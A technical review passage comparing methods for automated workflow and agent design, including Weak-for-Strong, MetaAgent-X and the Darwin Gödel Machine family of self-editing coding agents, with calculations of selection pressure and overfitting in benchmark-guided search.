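In *Weak-for-Strong*, Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write workflows for stronger models such as GPT-4o mini. Like AFlow, their system revises one workflow for a whole benchmark over several rounds. The Qwen model receives the task description, earlier workflows with their validation scores, and examples of wrong answers. It writes an analysis, then writes the workflow as a Python function. The framework specifies only the function's interface and provides helpers for calling the stronger model and running code.

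A new workflow earns a reward of 1 if it beats every earlier score, 0.5 if it beats the previous score but not the best one, and 0 otherwise. If the scores are 60%, 66%, 64% and 65%, the last three workflows earn 1, 0 and 0.5. The size of an improvement doesn't affect the reward, so one extra correct answer can earn as much as a gain of 20 points.

To collect training data, the untrained designer wrote five candidates per round and continued from the best. The main experiment used only 212 trajectories from five benchmarks, each one or two rounds long, and took about one GPU hour of training. The method, reward-weighted regression, maximizes this sum over the collected rounds:

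`Σ exp(r/τ) · log π(a | s)`

Here `s` is what the designer received, `a` is what it wrote and `r` is the reward. With τ = 0.4, the weights for rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 are 1, 3.5 and 12.2. The designer therefore still imitates failed attempts, but much less strongly. (The paper prints a plus sign in place of the multiplication. This must be a slip, because the rewards would then have no effect on training.)

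The table shows test scores with GPT-4o mini running the workflows. GPQA and HumanEval were not among the five training benchmarks, and the mean covers all seven:

| Method | GSM-Hard | MATH | GPQA | HumanEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | 52.5 | 51.4 | 39.6 | 90.8 | 64.1 |
| AFlow | 52.0 | 58.4 | 42.0 | 92.1 | 66.9 |
| Weak-for-Strong, untrained | 60.6 | 58.6 | 39.8 | 92.7 | 69.1 |
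| Weak-for-Strong, plain imitation | 57.2 | 61.9 | 39.6 | 94.3 | 67.7 |
| Weak-for-Strong, trained with rewards | 76.6 | 63.0 | 45.9 | 95.4 | 74.3 |

The framework accounts for 2.3 points of the 7.4-point lead over AFlow, since that much was present before any training. Training added the other 5.1 points, nearly half of them from GSM-Hard. Plain imitation of the same data lowered the mean, perhaps because it gives failed attempts the same weight as successful ones.

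### New tasks and new executing models

Weak-for-Strong beat AFlow by 3.9 points on GPQA and 3.3 on HumanEval. The designer's weights had not been trained on either task, but it did get ten rounds of feedback on validation questions from each. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues trained a designer on two sets of maths word problems, with GPT-3.5 running the workflows. Its workflows then scored 86.5% on GSM8K and 61.8% on GSM-Hard, compared with 76.8% and 40.6% for AFlow. The designer had apparently learned something about searching that carried over to similar tasks, but there is less evidence that this happens with very different tasks.

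MAS-GPT is not trained this way on each new task. On SciBench, a set of university science problems outside its training data, it scored 24.2%, compared with 21.1% for the best baseline. Its advantage shrank more clearly when the executing model changed. On the five benchmarks that Ye and colleagues used for all three models, its lead over the best baseline was 5.2 points with Llama-3-70B, 1.2 with GPT-4o mini and 0.1 with Qwen2.5-72B. All the scores in the training data came from Llama, so MAS-GPT may have learned to design workflows that correct Llama's mistakes in particular. The newer models also left less room for improvement on some benchmarks. MAS-GPT raised the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by 13.3 points on AIME-2024, but that is only four problems out of 30.

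For ScoreFlow, Wang and colleagues trained the designer with GPT-4o mini and then had GPT-4o run the workflows. They scored 97.7% on HumanEval, three points above AFlow, a difference of about four problems.

### Training the designer and the workers together

The models that carry out the workflow stay frozen in all three methods and in *FlowSteer* (2026), whose designer edits a workflow step by step and gets feedback along the way. If the executing model can't do a step, a better designer can only work around it.

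*MetaAgent-X* (2026) trains one small Qwen3 model both to design workflows and to execute them. The model first learns to imitate about 3,000 designs and 8,000 executions from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with four designs per question and four runs of each design. The designer's reward is the average result of a design's four runs, while the executor is rewarded for the result of each run. If design A succeeds three times and design B once, training favours A over B as a design, but it also reinforces the executor's work in B's one successful run. Every call within a run still receives the same reward.

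The ablation with Qwen3-8B compares ways of dividing the training. The first row is the average of the scores reported after imitation:

| What reinforcement learning trains | Maths (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, imitation only | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| Designer and executor at the same time | 36.7 | 25.2 |
| Just the designer's part | 38.6 | 27.5 |
| Just the executor's part | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| Designer and executor in turn, switching every 30 steps | 44.8 | 32.0 |

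Training both roles at the same time worked at first, but then training collapsed and the model repeated meaningless text until it reached its length limit. A likely reason is that each role's rewards depend on the other role, which keeps changing. Training only the designer helped little, since the 1.3-point gain in maths is about one AIME problem.

The fully trained *MetaAgent-X* averaged 38.3% over six benchmarks, compared with 27.7% for ScoreFlow and 24.1% for AFlow. But AFlow was tested with its published workflows, which had been found for other models, rather than with a new search. The single agent trained with reinforcement learning scored 29.1%, but it also lacked the imitation stage that had already brought *MetaAgent-X* to 32.2%.

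In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit from training the executor. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets and tested it on these and eight others, bundling questions into longer tasks. Without training, the workflows averaged 32.1%. Training the designer added 2.8 points, and training the executor as well brought the gain to 3.1. On the eight new datasets, the gain was 2.6 points with the designer alone and 2.4 with both. Training several of the system's agents together raised the gains to 5.0 points overall and 4.2 on the new datasets. In a separate test, a trained 4B model in one role improved results when an untrained 9B model filled the others.

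Guo and colleagues reward each role for output that the program can read, a valid contribution, a workflow that runs to the end and a correct answer. The penalty is the share of the role's own steps that caused a failure, so a designer with two faulty steps out of five loses 0.4 before weighting. When the reward covered only format and the correct answer, training the designer added just 0.07 points. The reward for validity added 2.07 points, and the penalty for faulty steps another 0.69. Most of the designer's improvement therefore depended on the reward for writing valid workflows, which it had barely learned to do from the final score alone.

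## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

*MetaAgent-X* trains one model both to design workflows and to carry them out. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) also gives both jobs to a single system, but it changes the code around the model rather than the model's weights. The system is a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code to fix software. Because the agent is itself software, it can also work on its own code.

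The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The Gödel machine would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite increased its expected reward. Nobody knows how to prove this about an agent built on a language model. In the 1980s, the program EURISKO modified its own problem-solving rules without proofs, but Ren and colleagues note that it depended on its user to judge the results and remove bad rules. The DGM uses a benchmark score to evaluate changes to its code, instead of a proof or a user's judgment.

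### One iteration

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ran the search on two benchmarks. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real open-source Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must change the code to pass hidden tests. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages, and most of the exercises need changes to just one file.

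The archive starts with one simple agent. It has a tool for running shell commands and a tool that can display a whole file or overwrite a whole file, but can't edit part of one. An iteration then has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
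3. The parent receives this request and makes the change in its own code. The result is a new agent, the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.
5. The child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. Otherwise the program discards it.

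The last step discards agents that can no longer edit code, since they can't solve tasks or produce children. It sets no minimum score, so a child that does worse than its parent stays in the archive. Meta Agent Search also keeps low-scoring agents, but only as examples for its meta agent, whereas any agent in the DGM's archive may write the next change.

### What stays fixed

The search doesn't change the weights of any model, the rule for entering the archive, the formula for choosing parents, or o1 and its prompt. The agent therefore improves itself only in the third step, when it carries out a change that another model proposed. Zhang and colleagues say they used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, but that the agent could in principle diagnose its own failures.

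The diagnosing model's prompt contains the benchmark's private tests for the failed task and the results of running them. The agent never sees these tests while it works on a task. But the child will face many of the same tasks, and the request that shaped it came from a model that had seen the private tests for one of them. In the worst case, the request could pass the child a solution to that task.

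The prompt is meant to prevent this by requesting improvements that would help with any repository. Zhang and colleagues also read logs and code changes by hand and found no hard-coded solutions. A subtler leak, such as a habit that happens to suit one project's tests, would be harder to spot. The choice of tasks adds to this worry, because 153 of the 200 SWE-bench tasks are labeled as coming from the web framework Django and the rest from just two other projects.

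Zhang and colleagues chose the Verified version of SWE-bench because human reviewers had checked that its tasks were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, as well as signs that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Training on benchmark data distorts absolute scores more than comparisons between two agents that use the same model, because the model has memorized the same material in both cases.

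### Choosing a parent

Each agent in the archive gets a weight that rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has:

`wᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−10 · (αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ)`

Here `αᵢ` is the share of tasks that agent `i` solved, and `nᵢ` is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor is an S-shaped curve that equals one half at a score of 50%. The second gives more weight to agents that the search has rarely used. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Only agents with a perfect score are excluded.

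An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.050. One that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.047 × 1 = 0.047, which is almost the same. In an invented archive of four agents, the chances would be:

| Tasks solved | Working children | Score factor | Bonus factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 0.500 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 14% |
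| 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.50 | 0.134 | 38% |
| 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 1.00 | 0.119 | 34% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1.00 | 0.047 | 14% |

When agents have the same number of children, the score matters much more. A childless agent at 50% has over ten times the weight of one at 20%. The formula favours high-scoring agents but shifts selection towards others once those agents have produced several children.

The formula counts an agent's children regardless of how well they perform. Nine children that all improved on their parent reduce its weight just as much as nine that all got worse. Children that can't edit code don't count, so an agent that keeps producing broken children keeps its full weight and remains a likely parent.

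### The runs

Over 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its best score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0%. For Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still edited the agents, but the agents used the cheaper o3-mini to attempt the tasks. The best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and by less on the full benchmark.

OpenHands, a human-designed agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude model, two more tasks than the best agent from the search. The search had therefore roughly matched a good open-source agent of early 2025. One run of the search on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, including $350 for each 60-task evaluation.

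Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions. In the first, the starting agent makes every change, so improved agents never work on their successors. This is Meta Agent Search applied to coding agents. The second has no archive and always continues from the latest working agent. The third keeps the archive but always picks the best agent as the parent. This greedy rule imitates SICA, another 2025 agent that edits its own code. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists SICA among the earliest agents of this kind.

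| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Fixed modifier | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The archive clearly matters. Without it, one bad change damages everything that follows, and the search made almost no progress. The other two comparisons are closer. Even with 200 tasks, each SWE-bench score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, not counting variation between search runs.

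Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot, which gives some evidence about run-to-run variation. The mean was 40.7% and the standard deviation 2.3 points, which would fit scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. All three would be well above the reduced versions' 28% and 30%. The full DGM's advantage on Polyglot is therefore probably more than a lucky run, although no repeat runs of the reduced versions are reported for comparison. They did not do the same check on SWE-bench, which is understandable given the cost.

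The reason self-modification helps is less clear. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents (about 41) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (about 26) when the modifier stayed fixed. Better agents may have made better changes, but the search also had more working agents and so more chances to find a good one. The fixed-modifier run cost less than half as much, about $10,000, presumably because the program tested fewer agents in full. A fairer test would have continued that run until it had cost the same amount.

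### What the best agent had changed

The starting agent's editing tool had to reproduce an entire file to change one line. Later agents could view selected lines and replace specific text. The search produced several versions of this kind of tool, and Zhang and colleagues report that agents with the same planned feature could perform very differently depending on how they implemented it.

Other changes affected the workflow. The agent began making several attempts at a task instead of one, taking earlier attempts into account in later ones, and used another model call to judge the attempts and pick the best. These structures are familiar from the searches over workflow code. They also cost more to run, and the score did not reward lower costs. Zhang and colleagues say that the better agents were generally more expensive, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

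The instructions to o1 probably also influenced these choices. They state that the agent is good at finding the right tool by itself, so its workflow shouldn't force it to use one, and they ask for tools that work in any repository. The benchmark was then used to select among ideas that the prompt had already narrowed down.

Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A greedy search would probably have abandoned both lines. Hu and colleagues made a similar argument about stepping stones in Meta Agent Search, but had no comparison to support it. Here, the greedy version did score lower, though the comparison rests on a single run.

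### New models, new benchmarks

If the changes really make a better coding agent, they should help with a model that played no part in the search. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the model inside the starting agent and the best agent. In both halves of the table, the first row is the model that ran the tasks during the search, and the Polyglot scores are for the full benchmark:

| Benchmark | Model running the agent | Starting agent (%) | Best agent (%) |
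|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from both benchmarks that the improvements carry over to other models. This is convincing for SWE-bench, where the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was even larger than with the original model. The gain must have been larger partly because the starting agent was so limiting. The newer Claude scored no higher in it than the older one, and its greater ability became visible only once it had better tools.

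The conclusion doesn't hold for Polyglot, where gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points are too small to distinguish from noise. Both Claude models' initial scores were also higher than o3-mini's final score. The search seems to have found ways around difficulties that o3-mini had and the Claude models didn't.

Transfer between benchmarks was lopsided in the same way. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the starting agent had scored 20.0%. Apparently, the tools needed to fix problems that span several files also help with small exercises, while practice on small exercises helps less with large projects. The SWE-bench agent's score on Polyglot is also the best reason to think that the private tests in o1's prompt didn't account for most of the gain on SWE-bench, since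 those tests would have been useless on Polyglot.

A separate search on Polyglot used mainly Python tasks. The agent it produced did about as well on the other languages as the agent from the search on all languages.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that scores well on coding tasks will also be good at improving agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that it holds only weakly. The scores that guide the DGM and SICA had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with long-term improvement across two benchmarks.

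Their alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), rates an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The ideal measure would be the expected score of the best agent that the clade will contain when the search ends. Nobody can know that in advance, so HGM estimates it with a simple ratio:

`estimate for agent a = tasks solved by its clade / tasks attempted by its clade`

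Here is an invented case with two agents, all of whose children can edit code:

| Agent | Its own result | Its children's results | DGM weight | HGM estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 | 20, 20 and 20 of 60 | 0.125 | 90/240 = 37.5% |
| B | 21 of 60 | 30 and 33 of 60 | 0.061 | 84/180 = 46.7% |

The DGM is twice as likely to choose A, whose children have all been a disappointment. HGM prefers B. (The difference in practice is smaller than this pair suggests, because the DGM could also choose B's successful children directly.)

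HGM picks agents by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options with using good ones. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that the results of the agent's clade make plausible. It then picks the agent with the highest draw, which isn't always the one with the highest estimate. In this example, HGM would pick B over A about 97% of the time at the basic setting. A new agent with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it is sometimes picked. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

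HGM also separates creating agents from testing them. The DGM tests every working child agent on at least 60 tasks, even if it fails the first dozen. After each task, HGM chooses whether to test an existing agent on another task or create a new one, so it can stop testing a weak child early.

Because HGM tests some agents on more tasks than others, it chooses the final agent by a cautious estimate of each agent's success rate rather than by the average. For example, an agent that has solved three out of three tasks has a higher average than one that has solved 45 out of 60. At a cut-off of 5%, however, the first agent's success rate is probably at least 47% and the second's at least 65%, so HGM returns the second. This rule also offers some protection against selection optimism.

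Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to the ideal measure could act just like a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs uses no resources and that every self-modification uses the same amount. The proof doesn't cover the ratio HGM uses, which averages over a clade instead of taking its best member. The practical case for the ratio is that it predicted long-term improvement much better than the other scores, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot.

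HGM's gain in accuracy was modest. Its best agent reached 56.7% on SWE-bench Verified, while one of the DGM and SICA peaked at 50% and the other at 53.3%. These percentages are consistent with 34, 30 and 32 tasks out of 60, which would put HGM two tasks ahead of the next-best system. SICA also ran into repeated errors after 45% of its budget. The reduction in computation is more impressive, since HGM got its result with 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours.

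Wang and colleagues then took an agent that HGM had developed with GPT-5 mini and ran it with the larger GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, another version of the benchmark. The agent matched the best officially checked human-designed agents.

### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

Coding is a special case because the skill the benchmark measures is also the skill needed to edit an agent. Getting better at judging research papers, for example, doesn't teach an agent to change its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the DGM paper, points out this limit of the DGM. It also objects that the DGM's diagnosis step, which uses o1 and a handwritten prompt, can't improve.

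A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can edit any part of the program, including itself. The meta agent starts with a very short instruction to modify any part of the code, and it has access to earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations left. In the main experiments, the method for choosing parents, the evaluation, and the model's weights stay fixed.

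Zhang and colleagues ran every method five times and report medians, which makes their comparisons sturdier than the original ones. On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the DGM had, rising from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 Polyglot search tasks. The other two tasks had nothing to do with repairing software. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted or rejected a paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot during training. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the test was to get the robot's body as high as possible. These are the test scores, with 95% confidence intervals for the medians:

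| Method | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM, as designed for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
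| Existing hand-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Most of the rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review came from giving answers in the required format. Zhang and colleagues explain that the starting agent scored zero because it didn't do this. A note that a hyperagent stored during the search describes a version that accepted 94% of all papers and still got 52% right, so better judgement accounts for only about 20 points of the rise.

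The zero scores for the reduced versions should be interpreted with the same care. The search handled both tasks together, and an agent that failed the first small test on either task got no credit for the remaining questions on both tasks. A meta agent that never got the format right would therefore appear to have learned nothing about reviewing, even if it had learned something.

Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted DGM is not statistically significant on either task, but they matched it without anyone having to adapt the diagnosis step. In robotics they also found a better kind of solution. The hand-adapted DGM often ended up with rewards that made the robot stand tall, while hyperagents almost always produced rewards that made it jump.

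Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had learned something general by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. They froze each meta agent and had it produce 50 new task agents. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0.0. Meta agents from the earlier hyperagent runs achieved 0.620 when they started with the original task agent and 0.630 when they started with their own. Transferring only the task agent produced a gain of 0.100, so nearly all of the benefit came from the improvement procedure.

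The transferred procedures had two useful additions, code that logs every generation's score and calculates whether the trend is upward, and a memory file of conclusions and plans. In the paper-review runs, for instance, a hyperagent noted that generation 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. AFlow's designers built a record of earlier edits into their method by hand, whereas here the search produced something similar on its own.

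This head start doesn't seem to raise the final score by much. When the meta agents could keep changing over 200 iterations, those with experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Earlier, 50 iterations with the original meta agent frozen had produced no meaningful improvement, so being able to edit the procedure clearly matters. A third run started with an existing hand-designed grader and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues say none of these results establish that improvement keeps accelerating.

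In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) borrow this design to develop optimization algorithms, using a self-editing agent and DGM-style parent selection.

### Group-Evolving Agents: sharing discoveries between branches

In the DGM, a child agent inherits only from its parent. If agents in one branch of the archive develop a better editing tool and agents in another develop a good way to test code, no agent will have both until one branch also develops the other's improvement. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, GEA, that removes this limitation.

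GEA picks two parents at a time, taking the two agents with the highest scores without any random draw. An agent's score is its success rate times the square root of its novelty. Novelty is the average difference between the agent's list of solved and failed tasks and the lists of the four most similar agents. An agent that solves 60% of the tasks and has a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. One that solves 45% and has a novelty of 0.25 ranks higher, with a score of 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225.

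Both parents share a pool of experience, which contains the changes made to their code so far and, for one task that each of them failed, the attempted solution, the log and the result. A reflection model uses the whole pool to suggest changes for each parent, so each child can include ideas from either parent.

In the comparison with the DGM, each method produced 60 new agents on SWE-bench and 40 on Polyglot. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two thirds of the SWE-bench run and the first half of the Polyglot run, then switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. A full SWE-bench run cost about $13,000 with either method.

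| | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 38.2 |
| DGM | 56.7 | 68.3 |
| GEA | 71.0 | 88.3 |
| Best hand-designed agent, with GPT-5 | 71.8 | 52.0 |

The switch to a stronger model must account for some of the rise in both methods' scores, but not for the difference between them. A larger problem is that the two SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks. The DGM's 56.7% fits 34 out of 60 tasks but no whole number out of the full benchmark's 500, while GEA's 71.0% fits 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. The runners-up's scores all fit 60 tasks, so they allow a closer comparison. GEA's third-best agent solved 63.3%, or 38 tasks, four more than the DGM's best. GEA was therefore probably better, though the size of the 14-point gap is uncertain. The comparison with the hand-designed agent on Polyglot has a similar weakness, because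 GEA's score appears to come from a subset of the benchmark.

Weng and colleagues also traced where the improvements came from. They identified nine important changes to the agents' tools. GEA's best agent had eight of them, five of which came from different parents. The DGM's best agent had five, and the other four were elsewhere in its archive. This is direct evidence for the problem that GEA is supposed to solve, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed to the score.

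In another test, Weng and colleagues deliberately broke an agent's code and counted how many iterations the search took to repair it. GEA needed 1.4 iterations on average over five trials, and the DGM needed 5. But the broken agent in GEA had a working partner whose changes and logs it could consult, so the result mainly shows that a working example makes a bug easier to fix.

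## How much selection the searches apply: a calculation

The developers of these searches report how many designs they tried and how well the winners scored, but not the optimization pressure, which is how far selection by score moved the winning designs from what the meta agent would have written without it. Three rough measures of this pressure are how much more likely selection makes the winning kind of design, how much information the search receives from the benchmark, and how much luck inflates the winner's score. Apart from the measured scores and costs, the figures below are new calculations from the published settings.

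### The best of N drafts

Suppose a meta agent writes 20 workflows independently, without seeing any scores, and the program keeps the one that scores highest. Any particular workflow is then at most 20 times as likely to be kept as it was to be written in a single draft, because there were only 20 chances to write it.

The average shift is smaller. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made each workflow, and averages this over the workflows that the selection returns. For the best of `N` independent drafts, it is at most:

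`D = ln N − (N − 1)/N`

This follows from ranking each workflow by `u`, the share of the meta agent's drafts that score lower. A single draft is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of `N` drafts has rank `u` with density `N·u^(N−1)`, and the average logarithm of that density is the divergence `D`. Ties make `D` smaller, because the program picks at random among equals. The formula gives `D` in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits, each of which is a doubling of probability.

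The table also gives the chance that a feature, such as a vote, appears in at least one of the drafts:

| Independent drafts | Divergence at most (bits) | Feature found in 10% of drafts | Feature found in 1% of drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (as in AFlow) | 2.95 | 88% | 18% |
| 30 (Meta Agent Search, most benchmarks) | 3.5 | 96% | 26% |
| 80 (DGM) | 4.9 | over 99% | 55% |

Selection of this kind can make a fairly common structure the usual winner, but a rare one often never appears among the drafts. Doubling the number of drafts adds at most about one bit of divergence, and reaching 10 bits would take around 2,800 drafts.

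### Why feedback can go further

AFlow, Meta Agent Search and the DGM don't write independent drafts. Each proposal builds on earlier ones, so the formula doesn't limit them.

Suppose a good workflow needs a code tool, a vote and a final check, and the meta agent adds each of these in one draft out of ten, independently. One draft in 1,000 then has all three, so 30 independent drafts have a 3% chance of including one. A search that keeps each improvement and edits from there can add the missing features in any order, and needs about 18 tries on average. If it continues until it has all three, the divergence is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, compared with at most 3.5 bits for the best of 30 independent drafts.

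This works only if each feature alone raises the score by enough to stand out from the noise. AFlow's search on MATH, which reached its best workflow in three edits, fits the pattern fairly well. The case is weaker for Meta Agent Search, because El and colleagues found no sign that its growing archive led to better agents. It may therefore apply little more pressure than a best-of-30 draw. Feedback can also reduce the pressure if it leads the meta agent to propose the same idea several times, as happened in AFlow's MATH search, because 20 rounds then produce fewer than 20 different drafts.

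### Information from the benchmark

A search can fit a benchmark's quirks only if it receives information about them. If it receives `T` scores, each with `n + 1` possible values, the scores carry at most `T × log₂(n + 1)` bits.

On ARC, Hu and colleagues ran each agent five times on 20 puzzles, so its score could be any of 101 values, from 0 to 100 successful attempts. Each score therefore carried at most log₂ 101, or about 6.66 bits, and the 25 scores together carried at most about 166 bits. The solution to one puzzle can hold up to 83 bits (25 cells with ten possible colours each), so the meta agent could have learned at most about two such solutions from the scores alone.

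The limit is much looser for multiple-choice questions. The answer key for the 32 GPQA validation questions, with four options each, contains 64 bits, while 30 scores with 33 possible values each can carry up to 151 bits. A meta agent could in principle work out the whole key, but only by writing workflows that probe the questions one by one.

A score contains far less useful information than these limits allow, because much of the variation is noise. If the true success rates of the ARC agents had a standard deviation of 5 points and the noise had one of 3 points, each score would provide about one bit of information about an agent's quality, and all 25 scores together would provide about 24 bits.

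Logs can carry much more information than scores. AFlow gives its meta agent the workflow's wrong predictions next to the expected outputs, so a single entry can reveal a reference answer. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6 bits, so ten tokens have the same capacity as all 25 ARC scores, though ordinary text carries less because it is more predictable. The DGM's diagnosing model likewise reads the log and private tests of a failed task. The scores guide the DGM's search, but most of the information about individual tasks comes from the logs.

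### Luck in the winning score

Take 20 workflows that are all equally good and solve each task with a probability of 50%. The program tests each one on the same 20 tasks and keeps the winner. An average workflow solves 10 tasks. The expected score of the best one is the sum, over `k` from 1 to 20, of the chance that at least one workflow solves `k` tasks or more:

`E[best] = Σ (1 − F(k − 1)^20) = 14.1 tasks`

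Here `F(k − 1)` is the chance that a single workflow solves fewer than `k` tasks. The winner's expected score is therefore about 71%, which includes 21 points of selection optimism. Its expected score on new tasks is 50%.

The example assumes that the workflows succeed and fail independently, which makes it a bad case. Three things reduce the optimism:

- More tasks. With 119, as in AFlow's search on MATH, it falls to about 9 points.
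- Repeated runs, if the model's answers vary. With five runs per task and fully random outcomes, it also falls to about 9 points. If a workflow always solves a given task or always fails it, repeating the runs changes nothing.
- Similar workflows. If two workflows solve mostly the same tasks, luck can't separate them much. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores halves the optimism.

AFlow's results on MATH show no optimism. Its best workflow scored 6.4 points above the blank template on the validation set, and its workflow scored 7.6 points above a plain model call on the test set. AFlow's candidates were edits of one another and ran on a model at temperature 0, so they probably solved many of the same problems. By contrast, MIPRO lost ten points between search and test on iris classification.

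Luck may have played a larger part in the Meta Agent Search result on ARC, because the winner had the best test score of all 25 discovered agents. The best hand-designed agent scored 8.0%. If that were the true success rate of all 25, the highest of 25 independent scores would still average 3 to 7 points above it, depending on how much the outcome for one puzzle varies between runs. The winner's actual lead was 5.7 points, so the ARC score on GPT-3.5 is weak evidence that the search improved anything. The results on other models are better evidence because luck in the GPT-3.5 runs can't explain them. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the three selected agents beat the best hand-designed agent by nine points.

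### The Russo–Zou bound

In 2016, Daniel Russo and James Zou proved a general limit on this kind of bias:

`bias ≤ σ · √(2I)`

`σ` measures the noise in one workflow's score, and `I` is the information, in nats, that the choice of winner contains about the scores. For 20 tasks and a success rate of 50%, `σ` is 0.112. A choice among 20 workflows contains at most ln 20, or 3.00 nats. The bound is 0.112 × √5.99 = 0.27, or 27 points, while the exact calculation gives 21 points. The bound is looser, but it holds for any selection rule and doesn't require the workflows to be independent or equally good.

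The bound becomes useless once the scores also influence what the meta agent writes. The 166 bits from the ARC search equal 115 nats, which gives a maximum bias of 170 points on a 100-point scale. To guarantee a bias below 5 points, a search would need about 600 tasks if it chose among 20 workflows written in advance, but about 23,000 after 166 bits of feedback. The formula can't rule out severe overfitting, but it doesn't show that real searches overfit that badly. A separate test set guards against overfitting with much less effort.

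### The gap between 38.0% and 30.7%

The DGM is a good test case because Zhang and colleagues measured its best Polyglot agent on both the 50 tasks that guided the search and the full benchmark of 225 exercises. The agent solved 19 of the 50 tasks (38.0%) and 30.7% of the full benchmark, which is consistent with 69 exercises. The starting agent scored 14.0% on the 50 tasks and 14.2% on the full benchmark, so the 50 tasks don't seem to have been unusually easy. About a third of the apparent 24-point gain disappeared on the full benchmark.

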